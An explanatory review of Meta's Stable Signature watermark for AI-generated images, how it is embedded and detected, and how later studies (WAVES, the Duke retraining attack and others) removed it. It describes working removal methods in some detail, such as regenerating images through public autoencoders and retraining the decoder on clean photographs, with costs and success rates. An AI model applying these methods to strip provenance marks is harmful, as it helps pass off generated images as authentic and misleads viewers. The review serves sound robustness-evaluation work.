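# How the Stable Signature image watermark fared under later removal attacks

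## What Stable Signature does and what its authors claimed

Stable Signature is a method for embedding an invisible watermark in every picture that an AI image generator makes. Researchers at Meta AI, the French institute Inria and Sorbonne University published it in 2023. The watermark is a fixed 48-bit string, called the signature, which a separate neural network, called the extractor, can read from the picture. A company that distributes its generator could use the signature to recognise the generator's images elsewhere, or to work out which customer's copy produced a particular image. Other research groups soon tried to remove the watermark, and their results should be judged against what the original researchers did and did not claim.

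*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) addressed a weakness in an existing safeguard. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code and weights anyone can download, already came with a watermark. According to the original release notes on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, the image-generation script added an invisible mark to each image to help viewers identify it as machine-made. This was a post-hoc watermark, meaning that the generator first made a clean image and separate code then marked it. Anyone running the software on their own computer could turn off the watermark by commenting out a single line of that code, with no loss of image quality.

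Stable Signature puts the mark into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the generator produces. The altered generator never produces an unmarked image that a user could intercept, and its code has no separate watermarking line that a user could delete.

### How the mark gets into the model

Stable Diffusion and many related image generators are latent diffusion models, which work mostly on a compressed version of the image called the latent. The model starts with a latent of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's text prompt. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, because every generated image passes through it.

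Training has two phases. The first produces the extractor and does not involve the image generator. Fernandez and colleagues took the design from *HiDDeN* (2018), a system for hiding data in images in which two networks are trained together. A watermark encoder takes an ordinary photograph and a random string of bits and produces a faint pattern to add to the photograph. The extractor is trained to recover the string from the result. Before the photograph reaches the extractor, each training step crops it, resizes it or leaves it alone, and half the time also applies JPEG compression. Training adjusts both networks to reduce errors in the recovered string, so they learn to use patterns that survive these changes. After about a day on eight GPUs, the researchers discard the watermark encoder and keep the extractor.

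Stable Signature does not use the watermark encoder after training, so the encoder's images do not need to look good. The method therefore drops the parts of HiDDeN's training that keep the watermarked image looking like the original. This lets the watermark be read more accurately and carry a longer message.

In the second phase the decoder takes over the discarded encoder's job, for one fixed signature. The procedure compresses a training photograph into a latent and rebuilds it twice, once with the original decoder and once with the copy under adjustment. It then computes two penalties. The message loss measures how far the bits that the extractor reads from the new copy's picture are from the chosen signature. The perceptual loss measures how different the two rebuilt pictures would look to a person. Training minimises their weighted sum,

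L = L(message) + λ · L(perceptual),

and changes nothing except the weights of the new decoder. It takes a hundred steps, fewer than 500 images and about one minute on a single GPU. For comparison, the authors put the cost of training Stable Diffusion from scratch at roughly $600,000. At a minute per copy, a provider could plausibly give every customer a generator with its own signature.

The weight λ controls the trade-off between image quality and how reliably the watermark can be read. In the conference version of the paper, Fernandez and colleagues lowered it from 0.8 to 0.025. The share of bits that the extractor read correctly after a set of combined edits rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the PSNR, a measure in decibels of how close two images are pixel by pixel, fell from 31.4 to 24.6. In their main experiments, the PSNR between marked images and their unmarked versions is about 30 decibels.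 They acknowledge that this is a bit low by watermarking standards, but argue that nobody outside the company will have the unmarked version for comparison, and that the altered decoder puts the signal into busy textures, where the eye is least likely to notice it. The standard score for the realism of a whole batch of generated images barely changed.

The second phase does not simulate damage to images, so any robustness the mark has comes from the extractor. Fernandez and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. They trained two reduced versions of the extractor, one with simulated damage and one without, and used each to mark a generator. Without simulated damage in training, accuracy after strong JPEG compression and after resizing was no better than chance (0.50 and 0.48). With it, accuracy rose to 0.90 and 0.91. Crops and brightness changes had almost no effect in either case.

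IMATAG (2024), a watermarking company that built a product demonstration on Stable Signature, attributes the difference between crops and resizing to the way the decoder embeds the mark in tiles of a fixed size. A crop removes some tiles and leaves others whole, while resizing changes the scale of all of them. The extractor withstands some edits without preparation, but developers must anticipate and train for others, such as resizing, rotation and JPEG compression. Facebook Research's *The Stable Signature* (2023), the public code release, includes a second extractor trained on blur and rotation, at slightly lower image quality.

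### Counting matching bits

Bit accuracy is the share of hidden bits that the extractor reads correctly. An unmarked image scores about 50%, because a random guess at a bit is right half the time. The detector counts the extracted bits that match the signature and flags the image if the count reaches a threshold, τ, even if some bits are wrong.

Where to put τ depends on how often one is prepared to accuse an innocent photograph. Suppose that on an unmarked image each extracted bit is a fair coin flip, independent of the others. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images wrongly flagged, is

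FPR(τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸,

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 48. There are about 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, and some 88 million of them agree with a given signature in at least 41 places. Requiring 41 matches therefore gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 10 million. With 40 matches the rate would be 1.7 in a million, which is over the limit of one in a million that the authors set themselves, so 41 is the lowest threshold they can use. (The formula in the paper counts only results strictly above τ, which would not give 41. One of the authors writes it with "at least" in his later lecture slides, Furon (2024), in *What is in the black box?*, and that version does.)

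The false-positive formula assumes that the extractor's output bits on unmarked images behave like independent, fair coin flips, but those of a freshly trained extractor do not. Before correction, one of its 48 outputs was 1 on about 95% of unmarked images, so any signature with a 1 in that position would almost always match there. Correlations between bits are a worse problem because they make matches occur together, so very high match counts are more common than the formula predicts. The Stable Signature addresses both problems with a step called whitening. It runs the extractor on a large set of unmarked images, records the average of each output and how the outputs vary together, and then adds a fixed final layer that subtracts the averages and recombines the outputs so that they are uncorrelated.

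The resulting bits are close to fair coin flips, but the most lopsided one still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.52 in a simulation of true coin flips. To test whether this was good enough, Fernandez and colleagues ran the extractor on 1.4 million ordinary photographs and compared the readings with ten random signatures. The formula matched the actual count almost perfectly at the higher error rates. Below one in a million, it slightly overstated the errors, which is safer than understating them. Fourteen million comparisons are far too few to observe an error rate of one in a billion, so the authors rely on the formula when they quote that rate.

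Telling users apart takes a higher threshold. If a provider has given out 1,000 copies of the model with 1,000 different signatures, the detector compares each image with all of them and picks the best match, so an unwatermarked photograph has 1,000 chances to match by accident. For small rates, the overall false positive rate is roughly N · FPR(τ), where N is the number of users. At a threshold of 41 matches, that would be about 3 in 10,000. Keeping the overall rate under one in a million requires a rate under one in a billion for each comparison, and the lowest threshold that achieves this is 44 matches, at about 0.76 in a billion. The detector can therefore tolerate four wrong bits when identifying one user among 1,000, compared with seven when only checking whether an image came from the provider's model.

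### What the mark survived

The authors tested the method on their own generator, which had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained on 330 million licensed images but used the same autoencoder as Stable Diffusion. They made 1,000 images with each of ten signatures and set the false positive rate at one in a billion, which again required 44 matches. The detector caught 99% of the untouched images, 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a crop to half combined with a brightness increase and moderate JPEG compression. Their headline figure, a detection rate above 90% for the severe crop, uses a looser false positive rate of one in a million.

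They measured bit accuracy on a longer list of edits. The last column of the table below gives it as a number of correct bits, to compare with the thresholds of 41 and 44.

| Edit | Bit accuracy | Average correct bits out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 47.5 |
| Brightness doubled | 0.97 | 46.6 |
| Crop to 10% | 0.95 | 45.6 |
| Median filter (a smoothing filter) | 0.94 | 45.1 |
| Combined edits | 0.92 | 44.2 |
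| Resize to 70% of the area | 0.91 | 43.7 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 0.88 | 42.2 |

At JPEG quality 50, the accuracy of 0.88 (chance is 0.50) means about 42 correct bits, one more than the looser threshold requires and two fewer than the stricter one. The authors give no detection rate for this edit. The combined edits average just over 44 correct bits, and the detector already misses a third of those images at the stricter threshold, so it would presumably miss more at JPEG quality 50. That is heavy compression, though, as the authors already class anything between 70 and 80 as low quality.

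The averages also include images that carry the watermark poorly. The decoder puts the signal into textures, so an image with large flat areas carries less of it, and the extractor can read nothing from a crop of blue sky. The method is also weaker when the generator fills in only part of an existing photograph. If the rest of the photograph is left unchanged, only the new patch carries the watermark, and bit accuracy is 0.89 before any further editing.

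To test tracing, the authors made 1,000 signed models, generated 100 images from each, and then added the signatures of imaginary further users. Among 100,000 users, they named the right one for 98% of untouched images and 40% of images after the combined edits, and they never named the wrong one. They suggest that even 40% might deter people, since a user who publishes three such images would be caught about 80% of the time. That figure assumes the misses are independent, which seems doubtful for someone who makes a lot of flat, simple pictures.

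### What the authors claimed, and what Meta announced

These results were good compared with what was available at the time. The best detector the authors knew of that looked for accidental traces of the generator instead of a watermark found half of the generated images and wrongly flagged about one real image in a hundred. On a platform that receives a billion pictures a day, that detector would raise about ten million false alarms daily, while Stable Signature at its strict setting would raise about one. Even if users left in the line of code that added it, the watermark that shipped with Stable Diffusion could be detected no better than chance after a crop. Marking images after generation with HiDDeN gave somewhat more robust marks than Stable Signature (0.98 against 0.92 after the combined edits), but that version had no whitening, so its false positive rate was not dependable, and a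 user with the code could skip the marking step. Stable Signature adds no work at generation time, and anyone who runs the model as supplied gets marked images, whether or not they know about the mark.

The value of that depends on whom the watermark is meant to stop. In his slides, Furon described the aim for ordinary users of commercial products as "Keep Honest People Honest". He dismissed watermarking as a defence against criminal organisations and hostile states, which can train their own generators. He put a question mark beside open-source generators, the case Stable Signature was built for.

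Fernandez and colleagues claimed that an attacker with no inside knowledge could not erase the mark without visibly degrading the image, and that fine-tuning the model to remove the mark also degraded the images it produced. They conceded that an attacker who has the generator's original autoencoder, or a leaked copy of the extractor, can erase the mark with little damage to the image. They also conceded that users who average their models together can scramble the bits in which their signatures differ.

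The Stable Signature paper called an attacker's access to the original, unmarked autoencoder a strong assumption, because a provider has no need to release it. That is true for a company starting afresh, but IMATAG pointed out that Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder was already public. This makes the concession about the autoencoder more significant than it first appears. The paper also stressed keeping the extractor private, while Facebook Research released the trained extractor with the rest of the code. This is normal for research meant to be reproduced, but a provider who wanted the protection would have to train a new extractor and keep it private.

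Very little of this reached the wider public. Meta's announcement of 6 October 2023, *Stable Signature*, said that the method "closes the potential for removing the watermark" by rooting it in the model. This is right about deleting the line of code, but as a claim about removal in general it goes well beyond the paper, which reports two ways of removing the mark. The paper's abstract calls the mark "robust to image modifications" and gives one measured example, the crop to 10%. In the announcement this became "No matter how a person transforms an image", the watermark "will likely remain". Even with the word "likely", that is a strong claim given the 65% for the combined edits.

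Meta also said that customising a generator does not disturb the mark, and named DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject such as the user's own dog. Its reason, that such techniques leave the decoder unchanged, is sound but does not cover a user who fine-tunes the decoder itself. The only technical limitation Meta mentioned in the announcement is that the method does not extend to generators that work without a latent. Meta left out the attack experiments, which fill a whole section of the paper.

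## Whether the mark survives changes to the image

Crops and moderate compression leave most of the signature readable. The original Stable Signature paper also tested several deliberate attempts to remove it.

### The authors' own attacks

The simplest removal tool is an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the marked image. This loses fine detail and may remove the watermark too. Fernandez and colleagues ran 1,000 marked images through four families of public autoencoders at several levels of compression. Autoencoders unrelated to the generator brought bit accuracy close to 50% only when the PSNR fell below 26 decibels, which they consider strong distortion. The generator's own autoencoder, in its original unmarked form, removed the signature while the PSNR stayed above 29 decibels.

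The researchers measured these PSNR values against the picture that the unmarked generator would have made, and a marked image scores only about 30 decibels on that measure before any attack. A result of 29 therefore means that the attack did almost no further damage. The 26 also overstates the damage, because an attacker starts from the marked image, and the values would be two or three decibels higher if measured against that image. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that artefacts from the watermark itself become a problem only at around 25 decibels. So an attacker with an unrelated autoencoder does lose some image quality, but perhaps an acceptable amount.

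Another attack assumed that the extractor had leaked. The attacker can then adjust the pixels directly until the extractor outputs a random string instead of the signature. This distorted images less than using unrelated autoencoders did. An attacker with the extractor could also write another customer's signature into a genuine photograph.

In reply to both of the attacks that need few resources, the authors said that a provider can keep the original autoencoder and the extractor private. This doesn't settle whether providers actually do so, or whether an attacker needs either one.

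### Removing a mark by adding noise

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described a general family of regeneration attacks. The attacker adds random noise to the image, or to a compressed version of it, and then uses a generative model to remove the noise. The noise obscures the faint watermark. The model has learned what pictures look like but nothing about the watermark, so it can restore the picture without the watermark. The attacker needs only the marked image, not knowledge of the watermarking scheme or access to the detector.

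Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what any detector can do afterwards. Suppose that the watermark moves the image by a distance of at most Δ, counted over all its pixels. Compressing the image shrinks or stretches that distance by a factor L, and the attacker then adds noise of strength σ. The share of marked images that a detector misses must then satisfy

miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − LΔ/σ),

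where FPR is the detector's false positive rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. What matters is LΔ/σ, the size of the mark relative to the noise. If the two are equal, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% must miss at least 98% of marked images, however cleverly someone designs it. If the mark is three times the size of the noise, the guaranteed miss rate drops to about 54%. A larger mark is therefore harder to remove, because the attacker must add more noise and risks spoiling the picture.

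In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues attacked four post-hoc watermarks, not including Stable Signature. They removed three of the four from more than 99% of images. They could remove the fourth, StegaStamp, only by using a diffusion model with a lot of added noise. As expected from the theorem, StegaStamp also changes the image far more than the others, with a PSNR of about 28.5 decibels compared with roughly 40.

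Stable Signature did worse than StegaStamp, although the size of its mark alone would predict a nearly equal result. Its PSNR is about 30 decibels, so it alters pixels roughly three times as much as a 40-decibel mark. But the theorem also depends on L, and a large mark helps little if compression discards most of it.

### The WAVES benchmark

The most detailed independent test came from the University of Maryland and the software company SAP. In *WAVES*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried 26 attacks on Stable Signature and two other watermarks, using three sets of 5,000 reference images and prompts. The other two were StegaStamp, which was designed to survive being printed and photographed, and Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The researchers set the false positive rate at 0.1%, measured the true positive rate after each attack at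 several strengths, and plotted it against the damage to the image.

To measure damage, they combined eight quality measures into one score. A score of about 0.1 marks the least damaged tenth of all attacked images, and 0.9 marks the most damaged tenth. The table gives averages over all the strengths of each attack. The damage scores are for Stable Signature's images, and those for the other two watermarks are similar.

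| Attack | Stable Signature: true positive rate | Tree-Ring: true positive rate | StegaStamp: true positive rate | Quality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion regeneration | 0.001 | 0.612 | 0.943 | 0.30 |
| KL-VAE regeneration (autoencoders of the type used in Stable Diffusion) | 0.217 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.21 |
| VAE regeneration (an image-compression autoencoder) | 0.516 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.34 |
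| Blur | 0.000 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 1.20 |
| Rotation | 0.594 | 0.375 | 0.357 | 0.65 |
| JPEG compression | 0.793 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.28 |
| Random noise | 0.870 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.39 |
| Crop, then resize | 0.995 | 0.332 | 0.540 | 0.46 |
| Embedding attack | 0.998 | 0.448 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| Surrogate-detector attack | 0.999 | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.10 |

After diffusion regeneration, the detector flagged one in a thousand marked images, the same rate as for unmarked images, so the attack effectively removed the watermark. Even the mildest version of this attack lowered the detection rate below 70%, and on average it reduced image quality about as much as JPEG compression.

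Stable Signature withstood crops and rotation better than the other two watermarks. Its weakness is specific to regeneration, and An and colleagues trace that weakness to the design. The mark enters only at the last step, through the altered decoder. Regeneration converts the pixels back into a latent and then uses a different decoder, which draws the same scene but replaces the fine texture that held the signature. Fernandez and colleagues had similarly explained that the generator's own autoencoder removes the mark because it changes exactly the band of the image where the mark sits, and Furon later expanded on this.

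Tree-Ring's pattern enters at the start of generation and affects the composition of the picture, so a new decoder leaves more of it in place. (Zhao and colleagues had considered Tree-Ring resilient to regeneration. An and colleagues disagree, and 0.612 is indeed a poor score for a detector.)

Tracing an image to one user among many is harder still. With a million possible users, An and colleagues correctly attributed 54% of Stable Signature images after JPEG compression, 40% after rotation, 5% after KL-VAE regeneration and none after diffusion regeneration.

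### Why the adversarial attacks failed

The last two rows of the table show adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to the pixels to mislead a neural network. An attacker without the real extractor has to design these changes using a substitute, and they may not fool the real one.

In an embedding attack, the attacker uses a publicly available image encoder as the substitute and alters the picture slightly so that this encoder produces a very different latent. This damages Tree-Ring badly, because its detector begins by running the image through the generator's encoder. Stable Signature's extractor is a separate network that doesn't use the generator's encoder, and its mark remained detectable in 99.8% of images after the attack.

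In a surrogate-detector attack, the attacker trains a new network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, then alters marked images to fool that network. An and colleagues' surrogates reached nearly 100% accuracy, but the signature was still readable in the altered images. They explain that many features can separate the two groups, and that the surrogate had probably learned different ones from those the real extractor uses.

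These results support half of the original authors' reply. Keeping the extractor private seems to protect the mark against this kind of attack, at least when the attacker does not know which watermarking method the provider uses. It does not protect against regeneration, which does not use the extractor.

### How fair the tests were

The blur result is probably the least important, although it looks the worst. The original extractor was not trained on blur, though it coped well with a median filter. The blur in WAVES was also heavy, with an average quality loss of 1.20, above the 0.8 that An and colleagues treat as the limit for a practical attack. Even their mildest blur defeated the detector, but a provider can reduce this weakness. An and colleagues report that training the extractor on blur and rotation made the mark more robust to both, with a marginal loss of image quality. They also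 suggest training on regeneration, but give no results.

The false positive rate of 0.1% favours Stable Signature. If unmarked images behave as the binomial formula assumes, that rate requires only 36 matching bits, compared with 41 or 44 at the original paper's stricter limits. At those limits, the scores for JPEG compression and noise would be lower than in the table. The crops were also gentler, removing at most half of the picture, whereas Fernandez and colleagues had removed nine tenths.

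A better objection to the diffusion result is that An and colleagues attacked a recent version of Stable Diffusion with an older one, and the two share a type of autoencoder, KL-f8, that anyone can download. Diffusion regeneration requires no knowledge of the victim's model, as An and colleagues say, but their test came close to the case that Fernandez and colleagues had already conceded, in which the attacker has the generator's original autoencoder. The score of 0.001 therefore does not measure how well the mark would survive if the provider had kept its autoencoder secret.

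Autoencoders other than the generator's own can also weaken the mark, and some nearly erase it. In the VAE regeneration row, a compression autoencoder with no connection to Stable Diffusion cut average detection to about half. The KL-VAE row averages four autoencoders, only one of which has the same encoder as the generator. The average detection rate is 0.217, and at least one of the four left more than 70% of images detectable, so the rates for the other three add up to no more than about 0.17. At least two of those three have a different encoder from the generator's.

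That seems to conflict with the original finding that unrelated autoencoders do visible damage, but the two teams measured damage differently. PSNR measures only how far the pixels differ from the original, while the WAVES score also counts how realistic and attractive the result looks. The appropriate measure depends on the attacker's goal. Someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph does not need it to match the original pixel by pixel, though someone who wants to keep a particular artwork intact might care more about that.

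### The problem with public autoencoders

An and colleagues conclude that companies that watermark their generators should avoid publicly available VAEs. Their example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, which used a public KL-VAE, according to OpenAI's paper. They describe this as typical of commercial generators, whose developers train the diffusion model themselves but use an existing autoencoder. If such a company adopted Stable Signature, an attacker could download the matching encoder and a decoder that doesn't add the watermark.

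IMATAG's objection that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is already public therefore applies to many commercial generators and to the generator in the original paper. A provider that wants the protection has to train a private autoencoder before the diffusion model, because the diffusion model learns to work with one kind of latent. Changing the autoencoder later would mean retraining at least part of the system.

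A private autoencoder would rule out the form of the attack that changed the image least, which removed the signature at a PSNR above 29. An attacker could still use an unrelated autoencoder or diffusion model and accept a somewhat different picture. How much the provider would gain is uncertain because An and colleagues did not test a generator with a private autoencoder.

### Attacks since WAVES

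Later attacks rely less on knowledge of the generator. UnMarker, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, alters the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies, where many watermarks have to leave some trace. *DeMark* (2026), which proposes a competing attack, says UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes per image. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker with general-purpose image models, including GPT-4o. When both methods could also crop the image slightly, the detection rate was 0.18 after UnMarker and 0.56 after GPT-4o. However, that comparison used Tree-Ring, and it is a poor guide to Stable Signature because the two watermarks behave so differently in WAVES.

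*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, ran 34 attacks on 32 watermarks, including Stable Signature. It found regeneration with FLUX, a newer image generator, among the most destructive. The regenerated images differed noticeably from the originals but scored at or near the top on quality measures that don't use the original for comparison. An attacker who only needs a good-looking image may therefore no longer have to accept a visible loss of quality. Fernandez and colleagues had reported that loss as the main obstacle for attackers without inside knowledge.

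Abud and colleagues conclude that only in-generation watermarks reliably survive regeneration, but the survivors they name are Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, not Stable Signature. Both put the mark in the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does. Stable Signature is the only one of the six in-generation watermarks in their study that relies on an altered decoder, so the explanation from WAVES still applies to it.

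Stable Signature did better when Abud and colleagues tried to overwrite it by adding a second watermark. Most post-hoc schemes without a secret key lose their original message when someone applies the same scheme again. Stable Signature withstood overwriting, even with its own discarded watermark encoder.

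## Whether the mark survives changes to the model

Regeneration removes the mark from one finished picture at a time. Anyone who has downloaded the generator can instead alter its decoder once so that every later picture comes out unmarked.

Whether the mark survives changes to the model matters most for openly released models. If a generator runs only on a company's servers, outsiders cannot change its weights, and the company could use a post-hoc watermark just as well. Once the company publishes the model, a user can delete the code that adds a post-hoc mark. A user can also avoid a pattern in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring's, by starting from ordinary random noise, so Tree-Ring's better record against regeneration matters little here. Stable Signature avoids both problems, but how much this helps depends on how hard it is to retrain the decoder without degrading its images.

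### Compression and purification

Fernandez and colleagues tested two changes that people make to models for ordinary reasons. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Bit accuracy stayed at 0.99 with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and with 30% of the weights pruned, but fell to 0.95 with 60% pruned. Image quality, measured by PSNR, degraded before the mark did. Quantization coarse enough to lower bit accuracy below 0.98 also lowered the PSNR below 25 decibels, and with pruning the PSNR fell below 20. Newer marks of this type seem similarly robust. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), which proposes its own watermark, reports near-perfect detection with up to 70% of the weights in each layer pruned.

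Quantization and pruning damage the whole decoder, so they are of little use to an attacker. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a more targeted change, which they called model purification. They repeated the fine-tuning that had put the mark into the decoder but left out the message loss, so the decoder was trained only to reconstruct photographs and no longer to hide the signature. They ran this for up to sixteen times as many steps as the embedding had taken and found it difficult to reduce bit accuracy much without visible artefacts.

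That experiment's conclusion is weakened because the published results come from training that scored the rebuilt picture only by pixel-by-pixel error. Elsewhere in the same paper, the authors compared several ways of scoring image quality while embedding the mark, and found that pixel error gave blurry pictures and more artefacts. The damage they saw during purification may therefore have come from the scoring method rather than from any difficulty in separating the mark from the picture.

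### Two customers who merge their copies

A provider that gives each customer a different signature also faces the risk that two customers could average the weights of their copies. Fernandez and colleagues did this with ten random pairs of models and generated 100 images from each merged model. The extractor still read the bits that the two signatures shared, but its readings were random where the signatures differed.

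Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits. Images from the merged model should therefore match each customer's signature on about 36 bits, the 24 shared bits plus about half of the other 24 by chance. Picking out one user among 1,000 requires 44 matches, so both customers would usually go unidentified.

When people combine their copies of the model, the signature bits that survive still carry information about who took part. Research on traitor tracing, which seeks the source of leaked copies, relies on the "marking assumption" that people who combine their copies can change the mark only where those copies differ. If this holds, a provider can choose signatures so that the combined copy still identifies at least one of the people who made it. Fernandez and colleagues were surprised to find that it held for Stable Signature, since they had not designed the method for it. They suggested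 using proper traitor-tracing codes but tested only random signatures, and a 48-bit signature is short for such a code. Combining copies is not a concern for a provider that only wants to recognise its own model's images and gives every copy the same signature, because averaging identical copies changes nothing.

### The Duke attack

*Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024 by four researchers at Duke University, describes a more effective way of retraining the decoder. The researchers trained it to reproduce unmarked photographs from their latents. A marked decoder initially adds the signature to each photograph it reproduces, but the training repeatedly corrects its output towards the original, so the decoder gradually stops adding the signature.

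Purification uses much the same idea. Hu and colleagues point out that a penalty on pixel error alone tends to smooth away detail, so they added a perceptual penalty and a second network that learns to distinguish the decoder's output from real photographs. Both additions train the decoder to keep fine detail while it loses the mark.

The attacker needs a latent for each photograph, and the paper describes two ways to get one. If the provider has released the model's encoder, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, the encoder computes the latent directly. If the provider has withheld it, the attacker has to search for a latent that the marked decoder turns into something very close to the photograph. This search requires only the parts of the model that a text-to-image user must have anyway, but it takes far more computation. Withholding the encoder also prevents honest users from using functions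 that start from an existing picture, such as filling in part of a photograph.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that carried a 48-bit signature. They ran it separately with 4,000 photographs from each of three public collections and judged the results on 100 images generated from text prompts. Their detector flagged an image if its bit accuracy was above 77% or below 23%. The lower limit catches an attacker who flips most of the bits, because too many wrong bits also reveal the mark. With 48 bits and their stated false positive rate of at most one in 10,000, the upper limit means at least 38 matches. This threshold favoured the watermark, because 38 matches are easier to reach than the 41 in the original paper.

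More than 94% of the images escaped detection, and average bit accuracy fell below 66%. This held for all three photograph collections, with and without the encoder. (The paper defines the evasion rate as the share of images "detected as watermarked", which is the wrong way round. With bit accuracy this far below the threshold, the figure can only be the share that the detector missed.)

To measure image quality, Hu and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the same score that had barely changed when Fernandez and colleagues added the mark. It compares two sets of images as groups. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numeric features, and the score measures how far apart the two sets are in the average values of those features and in how they vary together:

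FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero. Researchers usually compare generated images with real photographs. Hu and colleagues instead compared the attacked model's images with those of the marked model for the same prompts, so their scores show how much the attack changed the pictures and say little about how realistic they look.

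The FID stayed below 27.5 throughout. The table compares the attack with two methods that alter finished images, both set to reach a similar evasion rate.

| Attack | FID against the marked images | PSNR against the marked images | One-off computing time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with the encoder | 18.2 | 29.5 | 14 minutes | None |
| Retraining, without the encoder | 25.7 | 29.4 | 8,778 minutes (about six days) | None |
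| Pixel changes made with the real extractor | 5.8 | 38.9 | None | 651 seconds |
| JPEG compression | 61.5 | 28.6 | None | 0.04 seconds |

The times are for one GPU. The search for latents takes up most of the six days, but it handles each photograph separately, so four GPUs cut the total to about a day and a half. After that, the attacker can make any number of unmarked images with no further removal work. An attacker with the real extractor changes each picture less but spends almost eleven minutes on it. Retraining is therefore quicker from the second image if the attacker has the encoder, and after 809 images if not.

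Since the mark alone accounts for a PSNR of about 30, much of the difference behind the 29.5 could simply be the missing watermark.

### How far the Duke result goes

Hu and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 94% evasion rate is compatible with a true rate between about 87% and 98%. Even 87% would make the mark useless against a determined user. A more important limitation is that they attacked only one model, and an extractor trained differently might leave a mark that is harder to remove. Their FID is also unreliable because it comes from so few images, whereas Fernandez and colleagues calculated theirs from 5,000.

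A bit accuracy of 66% is still above the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the attack may leave a trace of the signature. It amounts to about 32 matching bits. If the bits were fair coin flips, about one unmarked picture in 70 would have at least 32 matches, which is far too many false alarms for a test of a single image. If a platform had 100 pictures from the same account, however, chance variation would largely cancel out, and an average of 32 matches would look like overwhelming evidence of the signature.

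The bits extracted from unmarked generated images are not equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even after whitening, the extractor was biased on unmarked images from Fernandez and colleagues' own generator, with one output averaging 0.68. A signature that matches several of these biases will score above 50% on images that never carried it, and averaging over more images does not correct this. Pooling could still work if the provider first measured how its signature scores on images from many unmarked generators, but the simple binomial formula would no longer give the false positive rate.

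Hu and colleagues repeated the purification experiment on their own model and also got blurred pictures with much of the detail gone, which is consistent with the original result. Their attack does, however, overturn the broader conclusion that retraining the decoder must spoil its pictures. Fernandez and colleagues had tried one form of retraining, with a crude measure of image quality, and a modest improvement on that method was enough to defeat the detector. This weakens the case for using Stable Signature in open models more than it weakens the paper's abstract, where Fernandez and colleagues claimed robustness only to changes in the image.

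The Duke result matters most for a provider that has kept its clean autoencoder private, so users cannot swap in the original decoder. The provider still has to publish the marked decoder, which is enough for the attack.

### Other ways of retraining the decoder

Wu, Li and Ni tried a different approach in *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (August 2024). They tested only a Stable Signature-type watermark, with a 48-bit signature in Stable Diffusion. Their attacker has the model's weights but not the provider's extractor. The attacker trains a substitute extractor, then trains the generator to embed a new message that the substitute can read, hoping to displace the old one.

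A new message of 48 bits reduced bit accuracy to 67.9%, close to the Duke figure, but the results varied erratically with message length. Messages of 32 and 40 bits reduced it to about 65%, while one of 36 bits left it at 85%. Image quality also suffered more. Every setting that brought bit accuracy below 70% had an FID above 40, and the settings with an FID below 20 left accuracy between 72% and 89%. These FID scores are not comparable with the Duke ones, because Wu and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with real images. The results partly support the original authors' view that removal reduces quality. Even so, 72% is only about 35 matching bits, so some of the gentler settings would also let most images evade a detector that requires 41.

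In a follow-up, *When There Is No Decoder*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better detector could make up for the loss. They used three methods that the Duke researchers had helped to develop. Each method makes several slightly noisy copies of an image, reads the signature from all of them and combines the readings, for instance by a majority vote on each bit. Against the 48-bit replacement message, the best method raised bit accuracy from 67.9% to 69.0%. The largest gain was from 74.4% to 83.1%, in a case where more of the mark had survived. Combining readings reduces random errors but cannot restore a signal that the decoder has mostly stopped producing.

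### Attempts to harden the decoder

The alternative is to train the decoder so that later retraining damages the mark less. Shaan, Banga and Mantri (2024) tried this in *RoboSignature*, a course project at New York University. They first devised an attack that retrains the decoder towards constantly changing random signatures. With no more training than it takes to embed the mark, the attack reduced bit accuracy to between 54% and 56%, at a PSNR of about 28 decibels. It reuses Stable Signature's message loss, apparently with the real extractor, which a careful provider would keep private. That may be why it brought bit accuracy closer to 50% than the attack with a substitute extractor did.

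The defence adapts a technique for protecting the safety training of language models. During training, it repeatedly attacks a temporary copy of the decoder, measures how much of the signature is left, and adjusts the real decoder so that more would survive the next attack. A second objective preserves the original signature and the image quality. Before any attack, the hardened decoders had a bit accuracy between 96% and 99.6%. After the random-signature attack, accuracy fell to 64–65%. That is about ten points higher than for an unprotected decoder, but it amounts to only about 31 matching bits, so a detector would still miss nearly all of the images.

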